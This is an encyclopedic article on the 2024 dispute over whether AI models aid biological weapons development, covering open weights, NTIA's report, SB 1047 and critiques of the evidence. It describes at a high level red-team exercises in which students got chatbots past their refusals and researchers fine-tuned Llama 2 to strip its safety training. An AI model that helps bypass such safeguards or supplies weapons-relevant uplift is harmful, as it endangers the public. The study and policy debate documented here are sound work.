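# The Dispute over AI and Biological Weapons in the 2024 Debates on Open Model Weights and California's SB 1047

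## The dispute, its terms and its two decisions

In 2024 two American governments had to decide how tightly to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and both debates were partly about biological weapons. The federal government was considering whether to restrict open models, which anyone can download and run. California was considering Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Neither restriction took effect. In its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advised against limiting open models for the time being. Two months later, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill.

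Few people know enough to make a biological weapon, and safety advocates worried that a chatbot could increase that number by supplying the missing knowledge. Opponents of new rules answered that studies had found no significant effect, that the information was already freely available, and that the advocates were exaggerating the threat. The advocates replied that they feared future models more than existing ones, and that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it.

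### Open weights and access through a server

A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the model responds to any input. A company can keep the weights private and still sell access to the model. Customers type into a web page, or their programs send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the company's servers run the model and return the answer. ChatGPT works this way. The company can see requests, filter them and close accounts.

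The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, and users run the model on their own machines. According to *Background*, the chapter of NTIA's federal report that explains the technology, users can then fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data, for purposes its developer never planned. The developer can no longer see or control what they do. Users also no longer have to send their data to anyone else, which is important to a hospital or a bank.

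Fine-tuning a model costs much less than training one from scratch, and it can be used as easily for harm as for good. A user can adapt a model to a language its developers neglected, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. NTIA's chapter *Public Safety* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, but the company running a closed model can respond, and it has defences that do not work reliably once the weights are released.

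Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because people who have downloaded them can pass on copies even after a hosting site deletes the file. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host to receive a takedown request. But the biggest models generally need commercial data centres to run, so NTIA thought legal demands would be more effective against them than against small ones. There are also options between open and closed release, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages with time for safety tests in between.

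### Uplift, marginal risk and null results

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do a task that comes from having an AI model. If two newcomers to a city set out for the same address, one with a paper map and the other with the same map and satellite navigation, the difference in their arrival times is the uplift from the navigation. A taxi driver who has worked the district for twenty years might get no uplift, so a figure for uplift means little without knowing who the person is and what they could use instead. The biosecurity researcher Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, wanted studies that compared AI systems with ordinary internet use, and called the risks "still largely speculative" until such studies were done.

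Marginal risk is the risk that a model, or its open release, adds beyond what existing sources and technologies allow. If ten shops in a town sell kitchen knives, an eleventh adds almost nothing to the risk of a stabbing, even if its knives are sharp. Nearly everyone who wrote to the federal inquiry, from Meta to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, accepted this way of thinking about risk.

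Agreement on the term "marginal risk" left open the choice of baseline. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it passed three comparisons: it had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from search engines and other technology (including smaller AI models), and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation. Under this demanding test, a danger that open and closed models shared equally would not count. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of small increases in risk could accumulate without any one of them looking serious. NTIA recognized some of these problems and cautioned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with such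 baselines.

A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant difference, that is, no difference too large to put down to chance. It does not by itself show that there is no difference, and how much it tells us depends on how small an effect the study could have detected. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a trial with 100 participants, those with access to the company's GPT-4 model scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not significant. The company acknowledged that a trial of that size could detect only very large effects.

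### Two kinds of model

Most of the 2024 argument concerned large language models (LLMs), which learn from text, answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Biological design tools are specialised models that learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design biological structures. Sandbrink introduced the term to distinguish these tools from LLMs, because he thought the two changed the danger in different ways. A language model passes on and explains existing knowledge, so its most likely effect is to let more people do what experts can already do. A design tool might let experts do something new, and so increase the maximum harm that a weapon could cause. He expected the two to converge, with language models letting non-specialists operate the design tools.

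The distinction matters for reading the evidence, since a study of chatbots and novices provides almost no evidence about what a trained virologist could do with a protein model. It also matters for policy, because developers were already publishing many design tools openly in 2023, and the field has grown quickly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

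### Three questions under one heading

The disputants often argued as though "does AI help people make biological weapons?" were a single question. There are at least three in it.

One question in the dispute is whether current AI models help people make biological weapons. Researchers can test this, at least in part, by giving some people a model and others only the internet.

Tests of existing models cannot settle whether future models will help with biological weapons. DailyAI quoted Christopher Mouton, who led the best-known study to find no effect, as saying that current models' failure to close the knowledge gap does not rule out later success. NTIA noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof of a danger serious enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

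The third question is whether open release adds to the danger. The answer depends partly on the other two, because publishing a model that gives no uplift adds no danger of this kind. It also depends on how well closed access prevents misuse. A model that gave substantial uplift might be tolerable behind a company's filters but not as a download. If attackers could easily evade the filters, the model might be about equally dangerous either way.

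A person's answer to one of these questions does not settle their answer to the others. Someone could think that GPT-4 was no use to a terrorist and still want the weights of its successors kept private. Someone else could expect dangerous models within a few years but doubt that restricting open weights would do much about them. A null result from tests of 2023 models refutes neither position, though it is a fair reply to the claim that those models were already giving substantial help.

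### Who was arguing

The defenders of open models included companies that publish weights, investors in AI start-ups and a number of academics. Meta and Mistral were the most prominent developers. Google and Microsoft had mixed interests, since they released some weights but not always those of their most advanced models. In its comment to the inquiry, the software company Databricks wanted open release allowed "even at the frontier level", whereas Microsoft asked only for assessments grounded in marginal risk. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was a leading voice among the investors. Consumer and civil-liberties groups such as Public Knowledge, which had no stake in selling models, also favoured a marginal-risk approach. The academics were the most guarded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found existing research insufficient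 to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons. Readers on both sides could use this finding, since it did not establish that the risk was low.

Safety organisations and biosecurity researchers made up most of the other side. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), for example, drew many of its authors from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and others from Cambridge, Harvard, the Legal Priorities Project and the Montreal institute Mila. Seger and colleagues did not oppose openness as such, and they also looked for other ways to achieve what open-source advocates want. People in this camp disagreed over how much the existing evidence showed. Sandbrink thought it unsettled whether the chatbots of 2023 taught dangerous material any better than a search engine did. The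 Johns Hopkins center instead emphasised permanence, telling NTIA that a developer's decision to leave dangerous capabilities out of an open model is "far from final".

Legislators were divided. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and majorities in both houses of the California legislature backed it. The findings that open *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) concern what "future development" of AI might make possible, including biological weapons, so the bill did not rest on a claim about existing chatbots. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, still opposed it, and the state's Democratic governor eventually did too.

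### The two decisions

The main events ran over eleven months.

- October 30, 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on models with widely available weights. A separate section ordered work on AI and weapons of mass destruction, "with a particular focus on biological weapons".
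- January 25, 2024: The research organisation RAND announced the results of its red-team study, an exercise in which people play attackers, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks*. OpenAI published its own trial on January 31. Neither found a statistically significant effect.
- February 26, 2024: NTIA opened its consultation with a notice that the Federal Register (2024) carried as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. Comments were due by March 27, and the agency received 332.
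- July 30, 2024: NTIA published its report, which recommended monitoring rather than restriction.
- August 28 and 29, 2024: SB 1047 passed the California Assembly and then the Senate.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost.

The executive order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by what the model could do. It had to be general-purpose, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and show, or be easily modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's first example was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons. Whether any existing model met that description was therefore nearly the same question as the one in dispute.

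SB 1047 instead defined the models it covered by the amount and cost of computing. Until 2027, a "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost over $100 million in computing, or one made by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A "critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

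Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, adopt a written safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of that protocol. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have used or released it. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had to send the state's Attorney General annual statements of compliance and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

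The bill did not explicitly prohibit open weights, but its duty of reasonable care extended to "derivatives" of a covered model, including unmodified copies and versions that other people had altered with modest amounts of computing power. A company would therefore have had to consider, before releasing its weights, what others might turn the model into. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so the company would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

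Most biological design tools fell outside both definitions. NTIA observed that, as of mid-2024, tools with more than 10 billion parameters were only beginning to appear. Few if any tools would have come near California's $100 million threshold. NTIA thought sufficiently capable ones belonged in the discussion whatever their size.

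## The 2023 demonstrations behind the warnings

The warning about AI and biological weapons reached Washington in 2023, before anyone had published a controlled comparison of AI models with ordinary research tools. It was based mainly on two exercises at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and on private tests that Anthropic commissioned of its chatbot, Claude.

Most of this evidence came from a small group of people. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, helped conceive both exercises and prepare a demonstration for the White House. Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, gave that demonstration, and his firm, Gryphon Scientific, tested Claude for Anthropic. An official who heard the warning from several sources that year could easily have thought they were more independent of each other than they were.

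### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one session of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. ("Dual-use" technology can be used for good or harm.) Students and instructors who were not scientists formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and several other chatbots, including open models. They spent an hour trying to get the chatbots to guide them towards an agent that could cause a pandemic, and could also use search engines on their own devices.

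At the end, each group reported what it had found and how much coaxing the chatbots had needed. The paper is based on these reports. Soice and colleagues called the method "a qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that it lacked pre-registration (a public plan, fixed in advance, of what to measure), repeated prompts and detailed records.

All three groups got the names of potential pandemic pathogens and information on how someone might obtain them. The chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but two groups got past the refusals and the third encountered none. Soice and colleagues thought much of the material matched what an expert would have chosen, though the chatbots had missed one serious difficulty. They concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified pandemic agents, LLMs would make them widely accessible, even to people with "little or no laboratory training".

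They thought the chatbots of the day could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, mostly because few publicly known viruses were likely to cause one, and only secondarily because of the chatbots' limitations or safeguards. They wanted outside experts to test large models before release, DNA suppliers to screen every order, and developers to remove the most dangerous research from their training data. They estimated that this removal would exclude less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

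### What a control group would have added

A control group is a group of comparable people who attempt the same task without the tool being tested. Here, the control group would have spent the hour using search engines but no chatbot.

Suppose a dozen people who have never baked spend an hour with a chatbot and a search engine and come away with a good recipe for croissants. Their success shows that the chatbot will sometimes give out a correct recipe. But they might have found an equally good one with the search engine alone, perhaps sooner. Without a second group using only the search engine, we can't tell whether the chatbot helped them, made no difference or slowed them down. They also haven't baked anything, so we don't know whether they could make croissants from the recipe.

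The MIT exercise was good evidence about safeguards. Developers had trained some of the chatbots to withhold dangerous information, and students with no relevant background got such information out of them within an hour. Showing this didn't require a control group. The exercise was poor evidence of uplift, because uplift is the difference between how groups perform with and without chatbots, and every group had them. The students could also use search engines, so even their success can't be credited to the chatbots with much confidence.

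### Llama 2 with its safeguards removed

The second exercise dealt directly with open weights. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported on a hackathon in which 17 participants had one to three hours to find out how someone could obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. The researchers chose a virus that they thought unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. The participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and none specialised in virology.

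Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. The "Base" version still had Meta's safety training. To make the "Spicy" version, Gopal and colleagues took a variant that other developers had fine-tuned to answer without regard to ethics and trained it further on virology papers. The added training made no appreciable difference to its abilities.

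The researchers also told participants to say that they were planning an attack. A real terrorist would not be so open, but the researchers wanted to imitate a future model with reliable safeguards, and they expected even Llama 2's imperfect safeguards to catch an openly stated intent to kill. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely. The Base model almost always refused to help, while the Spicy model almost always tried to. All but one of the participants said the Spicy model was much more useful.

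The researchers scored the results by checking participants' chat logs against a private list of the key information an attacker would need. No participant obtained enough information to get the virus, although one came very close. When participants missed an item, the researchers questioned the Spicy model themselves and got it to produce the item every time. They found that the model could guide a user through the easiest approach in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

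That proviso matters a great deal because the researchers already knew the right answers, so their follow-up tests measured what the model could produce for an expert questioner. The participants mostly lacked that knowledge and lost considerable time to invented facts and citations. None of them succeeded, and that result is a better guide than the follow-up tests to what an uncensored Llama 2 did for people who were not virologists.

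The study compared a model with safeguards to much the same model without them. This comparison is relevant to open release because it suggests how much Meta's training was holding back. The paper puts the cost of undoing that training at about $200, against an estimated $3 million to $6 million to rent the computing power for training such a model from scratch. The study did not measure uplift, because every participant had both the models and the web, and there was no web-only group for comparison.

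Gopal and colleagues expected readers to object that the information was available elsewhere, and replied that they were not claiming LLMs supply anything otherwise unattainable. They argued that people routinely ask chatbots for things they could look up because it is easier, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy and feasible. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group limited to the web, which would have shown how much easier a chatbot makes the work.

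The researchers' main conclusion was that releasing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons. This argument assumes that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from a released model, which the hackathon supports well, and that future models will be accurate enough to guide a malicious user through every step of acquiring a weapon. For the second premise, the researchers relied on the general record of improvement in AI, since an experiment with a single 2023 model can't show a trend. They accepted that open release of current models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but still proposed that developers who release weights should be liable for any resulting catastrophe and should have to insure against it.

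They withheld the detailed chat logs as too dangerous to publish, but offered to consider requests from readers with a legitimate interest.

### Anthropic's private tests

Anthropic disclosed less about its work than the MIT groups did, although it had more resources. Its public account is *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, a short statement published on July 26, 2023. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model. They used a version without the monitoring and enforcement tools used on the public service.

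According to the statement, the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas studied but more often in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help someone trying to misuse biology work faster than they could with internet access alone, and do tasks they otherwise couldn't. It described these effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the risks might become real within two to three years.

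Anthropic gave no measurement of uplift to support this claim about uplift. In the same statement, the company listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. There was no published comparison between the experts' 150 hours with the model and the same time spent with a library and a web browser. Anthropic later ran small controlled studies and found some uplift for novices in one of them, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail, according to the company's *Strategic warning for AI risk*.

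Anthropic published none of the questions, answers or scores, saying the details were highly sensitive. That is a good reason to withhold the answers, but less clearly a reason to withhold the scores. Outsiders had to take the company's judgement on trust, as the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn complained in *Propaganda or Science*. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported in November that Anthropic had declined to comment further on the findings.

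*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (Casagrande, 2023), submitted to a Senate forum on AI in December, describes the method more fully. Casagrande's team, whose members had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge needed to develop a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The models answered almost every question correctly at least once, and some critical questions nearly always, but they also often made mistakes or fabricated answers. An expert marking ten answers can pick out the good one, but a novice may be unable to.

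Casagrande's team and the developers also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. This comparison needed no control group because it tested models, not people, and it supported the forecasts of 2023 better than anything from MIT did. Casagrande thought that a year earlier his team would probably have judged the risk low, and that a year later models able to give real help might already exist. But he gave no scores, so readers could not see how large the improvement was. A model's accuracy on a list of questions also does not translate directly into a person's ability to make a weapon.

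### Two to three years

Anthropic's chief executive drew on the same research when he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on July 25, the day before the company published its statement. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, told the senators that some steps in using biology to cause harm depend on knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. He said existing AI systems could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He added that a straightforward extrapolation to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that they would "fill in all the missing pieces" without adequate safeguards.

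The forecast was more qualified than many later versions of it. It placed the danger between July 2025 and July 2026, presented it as a risk rather than a certainty, and applied only if guardrails were missing. A period without attacks would therefore not refute it, and neither would a well-protected chatbot that refused to help. The fair test is what models can do in that period with their safeguards off. Open-weight models are ordinarily close to that condition, and Amodei warned that bad actors could repurpose open models once powerful ones became available.

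Gopal and colleagues thought that a person with the right skills could map out several feasible approaches from published sources. Amodei's premise was that some essential steps are missing from such sources. If he was right, a model that filled them in would provide something a search engine could not, and the complaint about freely available information would be much weaker. But he described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing for more, so the public had no way to check the premise.

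The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Amodei left out the condition about guardrails when he delivered his forecast aloud at the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, had read the written statements beforehand, and in his opening remarks he put the timeline at two years or possibly less. Senators of both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

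Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests before new models are released, tighter security around chips and trained models, and public money to improve the tests. He described such testing as a science in its infancy.

### How officials received the warning

According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), Casagrande had already taken a small black box of test tubes to the White House in the spring. The tubes contained ingredients for a potential pandemic agent, which a chatbot had helped him choose. A longer passage of the article, reproduced in Chemjobber's *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024), identifies the chatbot as Claude and Esvelt as the buyer of the materials. Dance's New York Times article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, names ChatGPT instead.

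The box was weaker evidence than the written studies, though it must have made an impression. The materials were harmless without skilled laboratory work, and the chemistry blogger Chemjobber thought them about as menacing as a raw steak. An established MIT scientist had bought them, so the box also showed little about what an untrained stranger could have obtained.

The classroom exercise became more widely known than its caveats about method. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) described the participants as undergraduates, a detail that is not in the paper, though it warned that designing a virus on a screen is not the same as making one. On July 18, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and public health. The Office of Senator Markey's *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023) linked the bills to "increasing warnings"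 about chemical and biological weapons. Background material for the bills, in NC Political News' *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats*, cites the exercise as a study by MIT students.

Two days after President Biden signed his executive order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", Semafor reported. Officials had certainly heard about the demonstrations, but the timing doesn't prove that the demonstrations led to the order's provisions on biology. In his December statement, Casagrande said that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to establish how much LLMs could help an attacker, and he called this a major shortcoming of his own team's work.

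## Reviews of the cited evidence and the charge of threat inflation

In the autumn of 2023, a few weeks before Casagrande pointed out that nobody had run a proper comparison, the blogger 1a3orn came to much the same view. For *Propaganda or Science*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk they could find in one policy paper, and concluded that the citations gave readers "an illusion of evidence". 1a3orn also noticed that much of the cited work shared a funder, and wondered whether the funder had got the research it wanted.

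Critics often raised complaints about the evidence together with suspicions about motive, but the two need separate answers. A study's quality depends on its methods, such as whether it had a control group, regardless of who paid for it or what result the sponsor hoped for.

### The policy paper

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues discussed foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many tasks. They thought open release had brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI so far, but expected some near-future models to be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

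Seger and colleagues based much of their case on a contrast with ordinary software. When programmers publish code, outsiders find the flaws, and a patch usually fixes each flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Flaws in AI models are harder to find and repair, and someone who wants a model to misbehave has no reason to install the repaired version. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing powerful models would help attackers more than publishing software does. They wanted developers to assess the risks before each release and choose another form of access if a model posed a significant threat that outweighed the benefits of openness. They also wanted governments to step in when the stakes were high enough.

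They worried about cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance as well as biological weapons, so weak evidence on biology would damage only part of their case.

### Substitution and blockers

1a3orn thought that any argument for restricting open models on biological grounds had to pass two tests. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that LLMs can or will provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless if an encyclopedia explains it too. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that a lack of information is a significant part of what stops attackers. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

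A model could explain something that isn't in any library and still be of little use to a person who can't do the laboratory work.

Seger and colleagues accepted the idea behind substitution. Drawing on earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, they wrote that whether a publication helps attackers or defenders depends partly on "counterfactual possession", meaning how likely someone would be to get the knowledge without the publication. 1a3orn complained that they had left the proof to their footnotes.

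Both tests are matters of degree, and people disagreed about the degree. 1a3orn counted something as a substitute if using it involved "only a little inconvenience". A commenter replied that small inconveniences put people off more than one might expect, so a model could make matters worse even if all its information were public. On blockers, 1a3orn gave the example of a weapon for which knowledge made up 0.1% of the difficulty, so an LLM could remove only that 0.1%. But this treats the difficulty as the same for everyone. For a trained microbiologist with a laboratory, one missing piece of knowledge might be the main obstacle left.

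### From the claim to the classroom

In their section on misuse, Seger and colleagues wrote that foundation models "may therefore reduce the human expertise required" for dual-use research, and cited two papers.

Seger and colleagues cited two papers. One was Sandbrink's article on language models and biological design tools, which reported no experiment of its own. It described several ways LLMs might help an attacker and cited the MIT classroom exercise in discussing one of them. The other paper was the report of that exercise. The two citations therefore rested on a single experiment, which had no control group.

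1a3orn also found the exercise cited in a biosecurity statement by the think tank Helena and in an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group. Seger and colleagues had in turn cited Helena's statement. A legislative aide who read all four documents could easily have missed that they drew on the same experiment.

Some claims went further than the company documents cited for them. Seger and colleagues wrote that tests of Anthropic's Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks". Their source was Anthropic's statement of July 2023, which gave no data and called the effects "likely small today", words they quoted elsewhere in the paper. They also reported that a tester had used GPT-4 to design a new molecule and order it. 1a3orn found that the tester had connected GPT-4 to four specialised tools, and that the molecule resembled a cancer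 drug. 1a3orn thought anyone able to build such a system probably had little need of GPT-4's chemistry.

1a3orn conceded that Anthropic's testimony was "more than zero evidence" and the best of the cited evidence, but didn't think it a sound basis for policy while outsiders couldn't see the data. This seems right. Seger and colleagues did hedge their claim with "may", and their sources do support a possibility. But those sources gave no measure of how likely or how large the effect would be, which a government would need to know before restricting anything.

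The paper on the Llama 2 hackathon came out while 1a3orn was writing *Propaganda or Science*, which covers it as an extra case. Critics had objected that Gopal and colleagues trained the model on published virology papers and then blamed it for containing that information. On November 1 the researchers posted a second version of the paper, which stated that the extra training had made no real difference. 1a3orn pointed out that the paper contained no experiment comparing the model with and without this training, so readers had to take this claim on trust.

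1a3orn also parodied the researchers' main argument, that LLMs make dangerous information easier to find and understand, by rewriting it to be about Google. If search engines had only just appeared, the same paragraph would have been an argument for banning them. The parody shows that convenience alone can't justify a ban, but it doesn't address the disputed question of how much convenience a future chatbot would add.

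The broadest complaint was that none of this research, apart from Anthropic's unseen data, could have found that open models were safe. The hackathon partly supports this complaint. Its participants failed, but the researchers still called for new liability rules because their argument was about later models.

### What the researchers conceded

One of the hackathon paper's authors replied in the comments under *Propaganda or Science*, speaking only for themselves. The team had discussed adding a search-engine control but decided against it, for reasons the author didn't give. The author agreed that a control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and wrote that without one, the idea that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts "does not follow from the paper".

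The author also admitted that the team might have made the same case without a hackathon, by reporting that experts had got a model to guide them and expected it to do some of the same for novices. The team had thought that policymakers would find such a report less clear. The admission comes close to 1a3orn's complaint, since it suggests that the hackathon served partly to illustrate a belief the researchers already held.

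But the author stood by the main claim, which was about future models, and argued that LLMs matter because they act as cheap expert tutors as well as sources of facts. The author asked the sceptics whether they would bet on LLMs having almost no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years, and if not, why weapons should be different. 1a3orn replied that a tutor in ordinary biotechnology would help an attacker nearly as much as a tutor in weapons, so restricting open models would achieve little while closed models still answered innocent-sounding questions.

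Other commenters defended Seger and colleagues. Their paper says that existing capabilities arguably do not pass the critical threshold for the most extreme risks. A footnote adds that they neither claim existing models are too risky nor predict how risky the next generation will be. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this distinction, but replied that the paper was inconsistent about it, since its general recommendation was that "it is prudent to assume" the next generation could be capable enough to bring about some extreme risks.

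People can reasonably prepare for something they don't predict, as they do when they buy fire insurance. But precautions have drawbacks, and 1a3orn thought the policy papers played them down. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and 1a3orn argued that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit might outweigh the harm of even a hundred such attacks. The hackathon author thought anthrax was the wrong comparison, because a disease that spreads from person to person could cause a pandemic from a single release. Commenters added that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably be good enough to help with weapons too. Both replies have force, but they also raise the stakes of a wrong decision in either direction.

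1a3orn had chosen the paper as a fair sample of the field because several AI policy people had praised it. A commenter pointed out that all four of those people were its co-authors. One of the four replied that none of them had called the paper good and thoughtful, but accepted the criticism of the biorisk literature it cited and of how strongly it had argued.

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

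An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with close ties to both MIT exercises, offered another explanation for the thin public record. Biosecurity researchers often hold evidence that they think would be dangerous to share, such as a realistic way for a non-expert to recreate a past pandemic virus, so their views rest partly on material they can't publish. The employee acknowledged that if a researcher misreads a secret example, no outsider can correct the mistake.

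1a3orn accepted that this happens, but thought it raised the standard for researchers. An organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence, funding and bias. It should set out its full account of the risk, say in advance what would count against it, and pay trusted critics to work with it. The SecureBio employee liked these suggestions but doubted that secrecy was so unusual, since laws about spying and nuclear secrets also rest on information the public can't see.

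The comparison with nuclear secrets is limited because intelligence agencies answer to elected officials who can inspect the classified evidence, while a private research group does not. Secrecy about methods of attack also doesn't explain the missing control groups, because researchers can report how two groups scored without publishing the answers.

### Who paid for the research

Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in threats to human survival. *Propaganda or Science* traces links between Open Philanthropy's funding and the cited research. The sums are mostly grants to whole organisations, not payments for particular papers.

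| Recipient | Open Philanthropy funding | Connection to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | About $1.4 million | Employed two authors of the classroom paper |
| Helena | About $500,000 | Issued the statement on biosecurity |
| Sandbrink | $77,000 | Wrote the article on language models and design tools |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $4 million | Cited the classroom paper |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | At least $5 million | Research home of many of Seger and colleagues |

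1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have funded honest research that happened to lack control groups, and policy papers then misrepresented it. Or it might have sought and obtained research to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn thought the truth might lie in between, and softened the ending of the piece after criticism.

People who knew the field doubted that anyone had dictated the results. One commenter, who had worked for eighteen months at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, could recall only one project for which the funder had requested work on a specific subject. Another noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A researcher there had written the paper that 1a3orn cited for the view that basic knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. A third commenter blamed habit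 more than money, saying that AI safety people had taken the biology on trust because it was outside their field.

The grantees' findings also count against the cruder version of the charge, that funding dictated their conclusions. Sandbrink accepted funding and still called the risks largely speculative. RAND received far more, and in January 2024 it published the best-known study to find no significant effect.

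### RAND, Anthropic and OpenAI

RAND's funding also became a political issue. Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million that April for research on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could spend both grants at his discretion. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $2.5 million on the same terms, according to its records, and later gave another $6 million.

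The investigation also described ties to the companies that sold closed models. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. A senior Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had joined the trust that oversees the company. Critics suspected that talk of catastrophe benefited these firms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that only some companies could cope with government licensing of advanced AI, so it would entrench those already ahead.

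Open Philanthropy's spokesman called the idea that money motivated its work "misguided", and said rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. RAND said its guidelines prevented funders from influencing its analysis. Moskovitz promised to put any return from his stake in Anthropic into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025, the year Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving.

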